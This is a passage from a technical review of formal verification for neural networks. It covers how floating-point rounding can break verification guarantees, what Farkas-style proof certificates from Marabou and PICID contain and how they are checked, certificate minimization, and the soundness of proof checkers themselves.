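m − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

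Here m is the winning label's lead at x as the deployed network computes it, E₁ bounds the rounding error in that lead at x, and E₂ bounds the same error at every input within ε of x. The check must also confirm that no intermediate result is too large for the number format.

To see why this works, take any input x′ within ε of x. The exact network's lead at x is at least m − E₁, and moving to x′ can reduce it by at most Lε. The deployed network's lead at x′ can be lower than the exact network's by at most E₂. So if m − E₁ − Lε − E₂ is positive, the deployed network gives x′ the same label as x. For example, with m = 1 and Lε = 0.9, the input passes an exact-arithmetic check, but it fails the new check if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.06.

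The error bounds come from working through the network one layer at a time. If D₁, D₂ and so on bound the rounding error after each layer, then

Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ

where αₖ limits how much layer k can magnify the error it receives and βₖ limits the new error it adds. D₀ is zero because the network receives its input exactly. The new error grows with the size of the numbers in the layer and with the number of terms in each sum, which is why the check approves nothing at the standard distances on the adversarial networks.

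These bounds also answer much of the objection about the order of addition. The standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of n products is the sum of their absolute values times (1 + u)^n − 1, where u is 2^−53 in double precision. It holds for every order. In the example with 2^53, 1 and 1, the bound is about 3, which gives a range from about 2^53 − 1 to 2^53 + 5. That range contains both 2^53 and 2^53 + 2, so it doesn't matter which order the network uses. However, the machine-checked version of Murray's theory covers only one order, and the program that runs the check is about 2,000 lines of Python without a correctness proof.

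The price is that the check refuses some inputs that an exact-arithmetic check would approve. Murray measured this on complete test sets in single precision:

| Classifier | Approved, exact arithmetic | Approved, rounding included | Approved, rounding included and measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
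| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and measured how far the single-precision results differed. This gives tighter bounds than assuming the worst case at every layer.

CIFAR-10 loses 27.2 percentage points without these measurements. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses only 1.2, so network size doesn't explain the difference. But CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to ε (a factor of 207, against 35 for EMNIST), and larger inputs bring larger rounding errors for the same ε. The refused images aren't known errors, and much of the loss probably reflects pessimistic bounds, since Murray's search found no counterexample for any approved image on the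 original CIFAR-10 network. In float16, the check approves no images on any of the networks.

### Remedies and their limits

An easier approach is to subtract a fixed safety margin, such as verifying a network for ε = 0.1 but claiming robustness only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the verifier's error is smaller than the margin. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error in the computed radius reached about 1,000, and found that subtracting 0.1 from a computed radius could still leave counterexamples within the reduced radius. A margin works only if it provably exceeds the worst rounding error for the particular network and input region, as Murray's does.

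Outward rounding protects well against errors in the verifier's calculations. When Jin and colleagues used it to compute the radius for random linear classifiers, the success rate of their search fell to zero. But every part of the verifier has to use it. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that some tools round carefully while they propagate bounds and then pass the remaining cases to an optimisation solver that may not. PyRAT rounds outward on an ordinary processor, but its faster graphics-processor version relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction, so a user who switches to that version loses the guarantee. Tsao and Talbot are developing a solver called JET that rounds outward on graphics processors.

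Other verifiers try to cover rounding in the deployed network. Software verifiers can analyse the C code that runs, but they solved few of the problems in the benchmark by Manino and colleagues. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding to its bounds, and Murray counts it among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. Szász and colleagues dispute such claims where the order of addition can vary, and DeepPoly was among the tools that missed their hardest network. The allowance can also greatly reduce the number of images a tool can verify. Murray ran GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors, on five image classifiers. In its single-precision mode, it verified and correctly classified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of them. Even in a setup that undercounts the rounding, the share for CIFAR-10 fell from 41.26% to 3%.

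In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that can handle different orders of addition, but the paper is still in preparation. Murray's theory doesn't yet cover combined operations or the special routines that many accelerators use. Even the widely used TensorFlow library falls outside the main theory, because in single precision it replaces extremely small numbers with zero. Murray extended the theory to this case but ran the experiments with a simpler program. Anyone issuing a guarantee of this kind therefore needs to state the number format and the type of implementation it covers, as Jia and Rinard recommended in 2020.

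The remaining option is to change the network so that rounding can't affect the answer. If every value entering a layer is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Jia and Rinard observe that if s₀s₁ is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of s₀s₁ recovers the exact answer on any hardware. Szász and colleagues mention a related approach, fixed-point arithmetic, as a possible route to practical soundness. It keeps a set number of digits after the point, so its rounding error has a known limit. But coarsening the weights produces a different network, which may be considerably less accurate. A proof about the original doesn't carry over to it, so the verifier has to start again with the version that will actually run.

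## What does a proof certificate contain, and how is it checked?

A proof certificate for a ReLU network contains a tree of case splits and, at each leaf, a short calculation that rules out a violation in that case. The checker repeats the calculations and confirms that the leaves cover every case. If a sound checker accepts the certificate, bugs in the verifier's search no longer matter, but rounding in the deployed network still does. In practice, a certificate can contain hundreds of thousands of these calculations, and most of the leading verifiers don't produce certificates.

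### Refuting one leaf

At a leaf, the verifier has only linear constraints. Some come from the network, some from the range of inputs, and one from assuming that the specification fails. A violating input at that leaf would have to satisfy all of them, so the verifier needs to show that they have no common solution.

Farkas' lemma gives a simple way to do this. It states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when you can multiply each one by some non-negative number and add up the results to get an absurdity, such as 0 ≤ −1. Write the inequalities as Av ≤ b, where v is the list of unknowns, A contains their coefficients and b contains the limits. The certificate is a list of multipliers λ, and Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, sets out the three conditions that a checker tests:

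λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0

These conditions mean that no multiplier is negative, all the unknowns cancel, and a negative number remains on the right. If some v satisfied every inequality, multiplying and adding would give 0 ≤ λᵀb, which contradicts the third condition. A checker relies only on this direction of the lemma. The other direction guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution, so every leaf that the verifier can correctly rule out by linear reasoning has a certificate.

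Take the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) again, with x between −1 and 1 and the claim that y stays below 1.5. A violation would need y ≥ 1.5, which is the same as −y ≤ −1.5. In the leaf with x ≥ 0, the network outputs y = x, and the certificate looks like this:

| Constraint | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y − x = 0 | the network, in this case | 1 |
| x ≤ 1 | the input range | 1 |
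| −y ≤ −1.5 | the supposed violation | 1 |
| 0 ≤ −0.5 | the sum | |

(An equation can have a multiplier of either sign because it is equivalent to two inequalities in opposite directions.) In the leaf with x ≤ 0, the constraints are y + x = 0, −x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5, which also add up to 0 ≤ −0.5. No violation is possible in either leaf, so the claim holds.

Changing the multiplier of x ≤ 1 in the first leaf from 1 to 2 makes the sum x ≤ 0.5, which is not a contradiction because x hasn't cancelled. The checker then rejects the certificate even though the claim is still true, so a rejection means only that this proof doesn't work.

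The rule against negative multipliers is easy to overlook. The inequalities x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2 are compatible, but multiplying the first by 1 and the second by −1, then adding the results, would seem to give 0 ≤ −1. A checker that does not check the multipliers' signs could therefore accept a refutation of a leaf that contains real violations.

The claim is false for the network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). In the leaf with x ≤ 0, the constraints are y + 2x = 0, −x ≤ 1 and −y ≤ −1.5. Because x = −1 and y = 2 satisfy all of them, no list of multipliers can pass the three tests. A faulty verifier could leave this leaf out of the certificate, but it couldn't produce a refutation of it that a correct checker would accept.

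### From leaves to a whole proof

Marabou was the first verifier of general ReLU networks to produce certificates like these. In the format that *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* describes, a leaf has a list of equations and a lower and an upper bound for each variable. The certificate stores one multiplier per equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results to get a single equation, c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0. It then computes the largest value the left side can take, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one. If this value is below zero, the equation can't hold. For the toy leaf with the equation x − y = 0, the certificate is just the multiplier 1, and the largest value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

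The paper's own example has two ReLUs in a row. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives x₁ − x₂, and the second receives −2 times the output of the first. The verifier has to show that the final output can't lie between 0.25 and 0.5, which takes three leaves:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25. The certificate only needs to name the variable whose bounds conflict.
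- If both are active, the second receives −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2. An active ReLU can't receive a negative number.

The verifier splits on the second ReLU only where the first is active, since it has already dealt with the other case.

Between splits, a verifier tightens the bounds on its variables, often thousands of times in one run. Storing a proof of every new bound would use a lot of memory, and many of these bounds are not used in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps just two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the upper bound. When it finds a tighter bound, it replaces the old list with one that derives the new bound directly from the original constraints and the splits made so far.

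Combining equations can't prove bounds that depend on the shape of the ReLU. A ReLU's input is never larger than its output, so if the input is known to be at most 7 and the verifier proves that the output is at most 5, the input must also be at most 5. The certificate records this step as a lemma, with the multipliers that prove the output bound and the name of the rule that applies it to the input. Marabou and the checker must use the same list of permitted rules, fixed in advance.

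### What the checker has to confirm

To accept a certificate, a checker has to confirm four things:

- The splits cover every case. When the proof splits on a ReLU, one branch must assume that it is active and the other that it is inactive. On the toy network, x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 together pass this test. A certificate with only the first leaf fails, and so does one with the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ −0.1.
- Each refutation adds up, as in the table above.
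- Each learned bound follows from a permitted rule and from bounds that hold at that point in the tree. A lemma from one branch may be false in another. Lemmas also mustn't prove each other in a circle.
- The network and the specification are the ones the user asked about. A flawless proof that y stays below 2.5 is useless to someone who needs it to stay below 1.5.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in practice. Marabou simplifies each problem before it starts recording a proof, and its certificates don't cover this preprocessing. If a bug there changes the problem, every later check can still succeed. Troxell and colleagues found an error in which a verifier omitted eight of the nine other digits. The error was in a routine that ran before the main search, so a certificate that covered only the search would not have caught it.

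### Certificates from Marabou

The 2022 experiments used 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, known as ACAS Xu, each with 300 ReLUs. Marabou returned "holds" on 113 of 180 problems, and the certificates for these had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 each. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than verification. The true overhead may be higher, because the researchers switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that couldn't yet produce proofs.

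The checker rejected 77 leaves, about one in 19,000. A certificate passes only if the checker accepts every leaf, and the rejected leaves were spread over 16 of the 113 certificates, so 14% of them failed.

The researchers passed the rejected leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver that avoids rounding errors by calculating exactly. It took less than 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none contained a violation. Marabou's verdicts on these leaves were therefore right, but rounding errors had probably made some of its multipliers inaccurate. cvc5 would have been far too slow on the original problems. When the developers of a later verifier tried it on ACAS Xu, it solved none of the problems within two hours. It therefore seems sensible to use a fast verifier for the splitting and an exact solver for the few rejected leaves, although the user then has to trust cvc5 on those leaves or obtain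 a proof from it too.

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's own checker is a part of Marabou and also calculates in floating point. It could therefore misjudge a leaf whose total is very close to zero. (Researchers have since written a checker with exact arithmetic and a soundness proof in the proof system Imandra.)

### Leaving the arithmetic to the checker

A verifier may use bounding methods that are very hard to turn into multipliers, so the format in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* requires the verifier to record only the tree of splits, and the checker uses Gurobi to refute each leaf from scratch. This makes the certificate compact and easy to produce, but the checker must do much more work.

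*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the verifier NeuralSAT on the ACAS Xu problems. NeuralSAT proved 135 properties, taking 76 seconds on average, and produced certificates for 80 of them. The checker by Duong and colleagues accepted 58 of the certificates and ran out of time or memory on the other 22. Checking took 2,816 seconds on average, about 37 times the average verification time.

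The same researchers built a competing verifier, PICID, which writes out the multipliers. On the problems that every tool solved, PICID took an average of 226 seconds to verify and 114 seconds to check, while NeuralSAT took 49 seconds to verify and 731 to check. PICID's total time was therefore less than half of NeuralSAT's. This comparison comes from a rival team and covers only one benchmark, because technical limitations kept the team from generating NeuralSAT's proofs on the others. The checker had accepted over 90% of the certificates in its developers' own tests.

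### PICID and a standard format

PICID uses CaDiCaL, a SAT solver that searches for combinations of true and false values, to choose which ReLU phases to try. Marabou does the linear arithmetic for each combination. When Marabou refutes a case, PICID identifies which splits the refutation used. If the verifier had fixed ten ReLUs but the contradiction needed only two, PICID makes the SAT solver skip every combination that contains those two phases, because the same multipliers refute all of them.

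The certificate combines the proofs from both programs in Alethe, a standard format for solvers that mix logic and arithmetic. CaDiCaL's part shows that the cases cover everything, and Marabou's part refutes them using a version of Farkas' lemma that Alethe already includes. Carcara, a checker that isn't specific to neural networks, can then check the whole file with exact arithmetic. Because the format is standard, users can also run a different checker on the same certificate.

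PICID runs a quick test on each list of multipliers before writing it into the file. If the list fails, PICID leaves a marked hole in the proof. Carcara checks the rest of the proof and reports the hole, so the user knows which step still needs a proof.

Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four benchmarks. Without parallel processing, it gave these results:

| Benchmark | ReLUs per network | "Holds" verdicts | Certificates accepted in full | Average verification | Average checking |
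|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 300 | 95 | 94 | 631 s | 503 s |
| Cersyve (control systems) | 64–198 | 8 | 5 | 128 s | 45 s |
| SafeNLP (text) | 128 | 246 | 200 | 165 s | 67 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 512–1,024 | 209 | 201 | 367 s | 18 s |

Carcara fully accepted the certificates for 500 of the 558 "holds" verdicts, or 90%. For another 54, PICID reached its verdict during preprocessing and produced no certificate. Two certificates had holes, and Carcara rejected two others. The paper reports valid proofs in over 99% of cases, which is correct for the certificates that PICID produced but leaves out the 54 verdicts without one. The 90% figure counts those verdicts, so it is more relevant to a user who wants a checked answer.

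PICID got one problem wrong on Cersyve, the smallest benchmark. It answered "holds" where Marabou had found a counterexample. The verdict alone would not have warned a user, but the certificate had a hole marking the part of the proof where the mistake could have happened. Certificates are supposed to expose this kind of error, though one case is weak evidence about how well this works in general.

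PICID can't yet handle all nine wrong labels as a single problem, so the researchers split each robustness claim into nine problems, and the table's MNIST row counts each one separately. A user needs all nine certificates to establish that one image is robust. No single certificate shows that the other eight exist, so someone has to check this separately.

### Why a cheap check becomes expensive

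Checking one leaf or lemma takes very little time because the checker only multiplies and adds, using multipliers the verifier has already found. In the experiments on proof minimization by Isac and colleagues, an average Marabou certificate for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers for its leaves and lemmas. The checker processed them all in 66 seconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per list.

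Checking a whole certificate takes a long time because it contains so many lists, and each list gets longer as the network grows. Marabou's encoding has about two equations per ReLU, so a list for a 300-ReLU network has roughly 600 entries, and the average certificate has up to 180 million entries. Many of these are zero, which saves some work. On a digit classifier with 1,750 ReLUs, the average certificate had only 49,000 lists, but each took about 33 milliseconds to check, 150 times as long as for ACAS Xu. Checking took 1,633 seconds on average, longer than the 1,278 seconds Marabou had spent on verification, so checking a proof is not always faster than finding it.

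Parallel processing makes the imbalance worse. With 16 cores, PICID proved 110 properties of the ACAS Xu networks instead of 95, taking 618 seconds on average. But Carcara ran on a single thread, needed 1,014 seconds per certificate, and ran out of time or memory on 11 of them. Isac and colleagues suspect that the parallel workers repeatedly prove similar lemmas because they can't yet share them.

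Marabou can run out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store the growing proof as it runs, even on problems that turn out to have a counterexample and need no proof. With a 16 GB limit, it ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu problems.

### Making proofs smaller

Much of this overhead is unnecessary. Marabou saves lemmas as it finds them, before it can determine which ones the proof will need. The minimization method of Isac and colleagues works backwards from each leaf. If a variable has dropped out of the leaf's combined equation, the refutation doesn't use any bound on that variable, so it doesn't need the lemmas that tightened those bounds. The method then examines the remaining lemmas in the same way, allowing each to depend only on lemmas that Marabou found earlier, which rules out circular proofs.

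A further step removes lemmas that the proof doesn't need. A refutation only requires a total below zero, and the total is often far below. In one of the paper's examples, it is −2. Without a certain lemma, the checker would have to use a looser bound, which would raise the total to −1, but the refutation would still hold because the total would still be negative.

The researchers tried two versions of this second step. The one they consider best first removes the lemmas that depend on many others, since removing one of those may make more lemmas unnecessary. It gave these averages:

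| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers, before → after | Checking time, before → after | Verification time, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 → 53,145 | 66 s → 8 s | 266 s → 288 s |
| Cersyve | 163,592 → 51,493 | 14 s → 3 s | 87 s → 105 s |
| CORA (the 1,750-ReLU digit classifier) | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,633 s → 365 s | 1,278 s → 1,406 s |
| MaxLeaky (wine types) | 55,343 → 34,847 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | 61 s → 60 s |
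| Robot navigation | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | 0.55 s → 0.59 s |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 → 10,063 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | 15 s → 16 s |

Minimization made the certificates 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by about 30–88%. Verification took 7–20% longer on five of the six benchmarks and was slightly faster on the sixth. Minimization is well worth doing for anyone who intends to check the certificate. On the digit classifier, it added about two minutes to verification and saved 21 minutes of checking.

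It also saves memory, because Marabou can delete a lemma as soon as it finishes the branch where the lemma applies. The simplest version, which uses only the backwards analysis, did best. With it, Marabou no longer ran out of memory on any ACAS Xu problem and proved 107 properties, up from 82. The version in the table still ran out of memory on 20 problems and proved 96.

Users don't have to trust the minimization program. If it removed a lemma that the proof needed, the total at some leaf or in some later lemma would be wrong, and a correct checker would reject the certificate.

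Another way to shrink a proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose merging neurons whose outputs have similar ranges. In their example, three of the five hidden neurons output exactly 0, exactly 0, and between 0.09 and 0.11. Their weights in the next layer are 1, 1 and −5, so together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45. The smaller network replaces all three neurons with an unknown number from that range. As a result, it has a range of possible outputs for each input, which always contains the original network's output.

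The certificate would have two parts. The first would be an ordinary Marabou certificate that no output of the smaller network violates the specification. The second would show, layer by layer, that the smaller network's outputs include all those of the original. If both are correct, the original network also satisfies the specification. If the smaller network violates the specification, the violation may only be a result of merging too coarsely, and the method has to undo some of the merging and try again.

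Elboher and colleagues worked out the rules for networks that the verifier CORA has reduced, but they haven't yet implemented the method. They expect smaller proofs because the networks are smaller, which is plausible. But the wider ranges could make Marabou split more often, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### Verifiers without certificates

The fastest verifiers get much of their speed from the straight-line bounds that made the toy network easy. A certificate can also include these bounds. On the toy network, adding the two lines to the supposed violation, −y ≤ −1.5, gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.5 without any splits. But the checker then has to confirm that both lines lie above their ReLUs. In a deep network, the right line for each ReLU depends on the range of its input, which depends on the lines for all the earlier layers. The certificate would need to justify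 every one of these lines.

PICID avoids the problem by not using such methods, which its developers say is why it doesn't scale as well as the leading verifiers. On ACAS Xu, it proved 95 properties on one core and 110 on sixteen, while NeuralSAT proved 135. The developers plan to extend proof production to these methods, which would probably increase the use of certificates more than further work on their size would.

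Isac and colleagues say that only "a handful" of verifiers currently produce proofs, and the ones they discuss for general ReLU networks are Marabou and NeuralSAT. They mention no certificates from PyRAT, nnenum or NNV, and for CORA there is only the proposal by Elboher and colleagues. The format by Duong and colleagues could record α,β-CROWN's splits, but VNN-COMP doesn't require certificates, so α,β-CROWN's clean record there is based on verdicts without certificates.

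## Who checks the checker?

A checker is also a program, so a certificate moves trust from one program to another without removing the need for it. Someone who doubts the verifier Marabou can run a checker on its certificate, and if they also doubt the checker, they can look for a proof that it is sound. But another program checked that proof, a compiler translated the checker into machine code, and a processor ran it. The chain eventually reaches parts that nobody has formally checked, so trust in the certificate should depend on how likely those parts are to be wrong.

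The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted certificate to justify belief but that nothing else checks. It contains more than code. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues built a minimal checker for proofs about machine-language programs. Their trusted base consists of the logic, the formal definition of a safe program, and the checker. A certificate for a neural network likewise depends on a correct formal description of the network and the property.

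### A checker small enough to read

The usual strategy is to keep the checker small. Under the de Bruijn criterion, a proof system should store each proof in full, in steps simple enough for a short independent program to check against a few logical rules. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) quotes the definition by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, who note that the proof may take up several megabytes while the program stays small. A sceptic can then run a different checker or write one. The LCF architecture instead puts the logical rules in a small kernel and uses the programming language's type system to stop any other code from creating a theorem. You then trust the kernel and don't need to store the proof.

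Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asks how a computer file could give anyone a reason to believe Fermat's last theorem. He separates the question of whether the file is a derivation in the stated formal system from the question of whether the derived statement is Fermat's last theorem.

A machine can answer the first question if you trust the checker, and Pollack prefers to gain that trust by reading the checker's code. He repeats J Moore's remark that, for a long time, the prover NQTHM was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe them would have done better to read the proofs. This changed only when someone used NQTHM for a proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

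The same comparison works for neural networks. The certificate for the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has two leaves, which take less effort to read than any checker. A real Marabou certificate can contain hundreds of thousands of lists of multipliers, so reading the checker is the only realistic option. But a short checker doesn't help much if it relies on a long program. Someone who has read all 800 lines of the checker by Duong and colleagues still has to trust Gurobi's results for the leaves.

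No machine can answer Pollack's second question, because answering it means comparing a formal statement with an informal idea. A person has to read the statement, the definitions it uses and any assumptions, but can skip the proof. Murray worked this way on the theory of rounding errors. Generative AI helped write the formal proofs, the proof system Rocq checked them, and Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements.

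### A soundness proof for Marabou's checker

Marabou's first checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, and nobody has proved it sound. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present a replacement that uses exact arithmetic. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they can prove properties of the same code they run.

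The checker receives a problem with four parts: a table of equations A, lists of lower and upper bounds l and u, and a list C of the network's ReLUs. It also receives the proof tree T. The soundness theorem is:

if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then no x satisfies Ax = 0, l ≤ x ≤ u and every ReLU in C

Here x lists the values of all the variables, including the neurons. To see why the theorem holds, suppose that the checker accepted a tree although some x satisfied all the constraints. At a split on a ReLU, the neuron's input is either negative or not, so x also satisfies the constraints of one of the two branches. Repeating this at each split leads to a leaf whose constraints x satisfies. But the checker has confirmed that the multipliers at that leaf rule out every solution, which is a contradiction. Desmartin and colleagues prove this by induction, with one lemma for the leaves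 and others to show that splits cover every case.

One of those lemmas is misstated in the paper. It requires the neuron's input to be at most 0 in both branches of a ReLU split, which leaves out every positive input. This is evidently a misprint, since the code in the same paper sets the bounds correctly. A reader could easily miss it, but a sound prover could not have accepted the lemma as printed, because it is false.

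This work took several years. In 2023, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* presented the program without a finished soundness proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) proved the central step for the leaves and some facts about the tree. The later theorem covers the whole tree.

Exact arithmetic is slow. The final tests used two sets of small networks and gave these averages:

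| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs per network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates compared | 276 | 180 |
| Marabou's verification time | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking time, C++ | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Checking time, Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

The Imandra checker was about 8,000 times slower than the C++ checker on the first set and about 900 times slower on the second. Desmartin and colleagues report a slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times, but they are comparing Imandra's checking time with the time Marabou took to find the proof. They suspect that most of the difference comes from the exact arithmetic and the simple data structures, which they chose for being easy to reason about.

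Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates, so the tests revealed no mistake in the C++ program. The tests covered only certificates smaller than 5 MB. On the ACAS Xu networks, the 2023 version was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker and took up to 40 minutes.

The theorem leaves several things to trust:

- Imandra itself, along with whatever compiles and runs the code. Someone who doubts Imandra could repeat the proof in another system, such as Isabelle or Lean, but nobody seems to have done so.
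- The rules that derive a new bound from the shape of a ReLU. The Imandra checker implements them, but the soundness proof doesn't cover them, and the researchers switched them off for the speed tests. Marabou needs these rules for larger problems.
- The translation of the network and the specification into A, u, l and C. The theorem starts from the translated problem.

### Proving the certifier sound instead

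Tobler and colleagues avoided certificates by proving in Dafny that their robustness certifier is sound. Its answers depend on L, the upper limit on how fast the winning score's lead can change. Leino and colleagues designed an earlier certifier of this kind, whose errors suggest how much a proof about the code is worth.

One bug made the program compute a value of L that was far too small for networks with tiny weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which barely changes what the network does. The old certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. For 8,682 of the images it had approved, the researchers found a nearby input that the network labeled differently.

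A separate bug made it approve any input whose scores were all equal, at every distance, even though the smallest change can decide the label in a tie. Rounding could also reduce L to 0. The design itself was also flawed, because it estimated L by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below and so can give an L that is too small to be safe. Tobler and colleagues used a slower method that approaches the true value from above.

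The Dafny proof rules out all of these errors. Its theorem is also easy to read. It defines a network as a sequence of matrices with ReLUs in between, defines distance and the winning label, and states that no input within ε of an approved one has a different label. A user can answer Pollack's second question by comparing these definitions with the intended meaning of "robust".

This approach requires most of the work at the start. Tobler and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a program correct takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. Computing L in exact fractions is also prohibitively slow for large networks, according to Murray, but it happens only once per network, and each input then takes milliseconds. With certificates, the checker also needs to be proved sound only once, but every verdict needs its own certificate and check. In the Imandra tests, that check took almost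 five times as long as the verification.

In return, certificates are much more flexible. Tobler and colleagues' certifier handles only robustness under one measure of distance, and because its L is conservative, it can fail to certify inputs that are robust. The Imandra checker could support any linear condition on the output. Marabou's developers can also rewrite their search without touching the soundness proof, since a new bug in the search could make the checker reject proofs but not accept a false one. The verified certifier therefore seems best for quickly approving many inputs to one network, and certificates seem best for a few important properties that a simple method can't prove.

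The regress also appears in the Dafny proof. Dafny turns questions about a program into logical formulas and normally passes them to z3, a large general-purpose solver. When z3 returns "unsatisfiable", Dafny accepts that step without a certificate. So the certifier's soundness proof depends on results that come without certificates from a complicated program, just as a "holds" from an ordinary network verifier does.

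### Errors in real checkers

There is little evidence on how often checkers for neural networks fail, but there is some for general-purpose logic tools. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. The paper is a single-author preprint that does not cover neural networks, and AI agents wrote all of its code and proofs.

One defect is in drat-trim, a widely used checker for proofs in propositional logic. It treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula requires x₈ to be true and x₁₀ to be false, and the second requirement is written as −010, drat-trim reads the formula as requiring x₈ to be both true and false. It then accepts a proof that the formula has no solution. A companion program, lrat-check, accepts a final contradiction without any steps that lead to it. The third checker, lrat-trim,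 draws an invalid conclusion from a clause that is always true.

A solver is unlikely to write −010 by accident, so the first defect mainly helps someone who wants to deceive the checker. The defect in lrat-check is more worrying because a faulty solver could plausibly leave out the justification for its last step, which is the kind of mistake a checker should catch. Philipp's tests produced 229 cases of this pattern.

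Four of the solvers, including z3, returned "unsatisfiable" for formulas that have solutions, which corresponds to a false "holds". z3's errors involved either its theory of finite sets or options that are off by default, so they give no particular reason to doubt the Dafny proof.

These findings are easier to believe than most results in a single-author preprint, because each comes with a short example that anyone can run. The maintainers of the solver clasp fixed both errors that Philipp reported, and lrat-trim's maintainer confirmed the defect in its latest release. The findings show that popular checkers can contain serious errors for years, but not how often a checker accepts a false proof in normal use.

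### A valid proof of the wrong problem

The fifth solver, Sundance, produces proofs. Its error is different because a proof can be valid without being about the user's problem. In Philipp's example, a script temporarily assumes that x = 1, withdraws that assumption, then assumes that x = 2 and checks whether this is possible, which it is. Sundance ignores the withdrawal, reports that there is no solution, and issues a proof that x can't be both 1 and 2. Philipp's own verified checker correctly accepts this proof.

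The same thing could happen with a neural network. The altered toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) violates the claim that y stays below 1.5. If the program that converts it into equations wrote the 2 as a 1, the verifier would receive the original toy network, for which the claim is true, and produce a valid certificate. The Imandra checker would accept the certificate, and the checker's soundness theorem would still hold, because it concerns only the equations the checker received.

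Philipp's remedy is to have the checker read the user's original file and accept only assumptions that appear there. The checker then does the translation itself, so users must trust that translation unless someone proves it correct. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their soundness proof to specifications in a more readable language, with a verified translation into equations.

### Where the chain ends

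Philipp tries to limit the regress by using two checkers for most types of certificate. The proof system Isabelle, which has a small LCF-style kernel, generates one checker from a definition it has proved sound. The other is a faster Rust program, verified with Verus. Where both checkers run, a false certificate passes only if both accept it.

Verus also relies on z3, so Philipp modified z3 to write certificates for its answers. The checkers then certified all 3,726 answers that Verus needed to verify the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. For every answer, a checker generated from Isabelle also accepted the proof, so the result doesn't rely only on the fast checkers checking proofs about themselves. The Isabelle checkers don't depend on Verus, which matters because the version of Verus in use has three known bugs that can let it accept a false claim.

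The paper also lists what users still have to trust, including the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates programs into logic, the specifications, the programs that read input files and the code that prints the answer. In one test, a checker altered to print "verified" whenever it rejected a proof still passed Verus's checks, because the soundness proof covered the checker's decision but not the printed message. Philipp has since extended the proof to cover most of the printing step.

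The trusted code for all five formats comes to about 13,500 lines, not counting the kernel, the compilers, Verus and the tools that enforce the project's rules. That isn't small, given that α,β-CROWN has about 20,000 lines. For propositional proofs alone, the trusted code is only about 1,100 lines. A human reviewed the specifications, but no human has read the trusted programs that parse the input.

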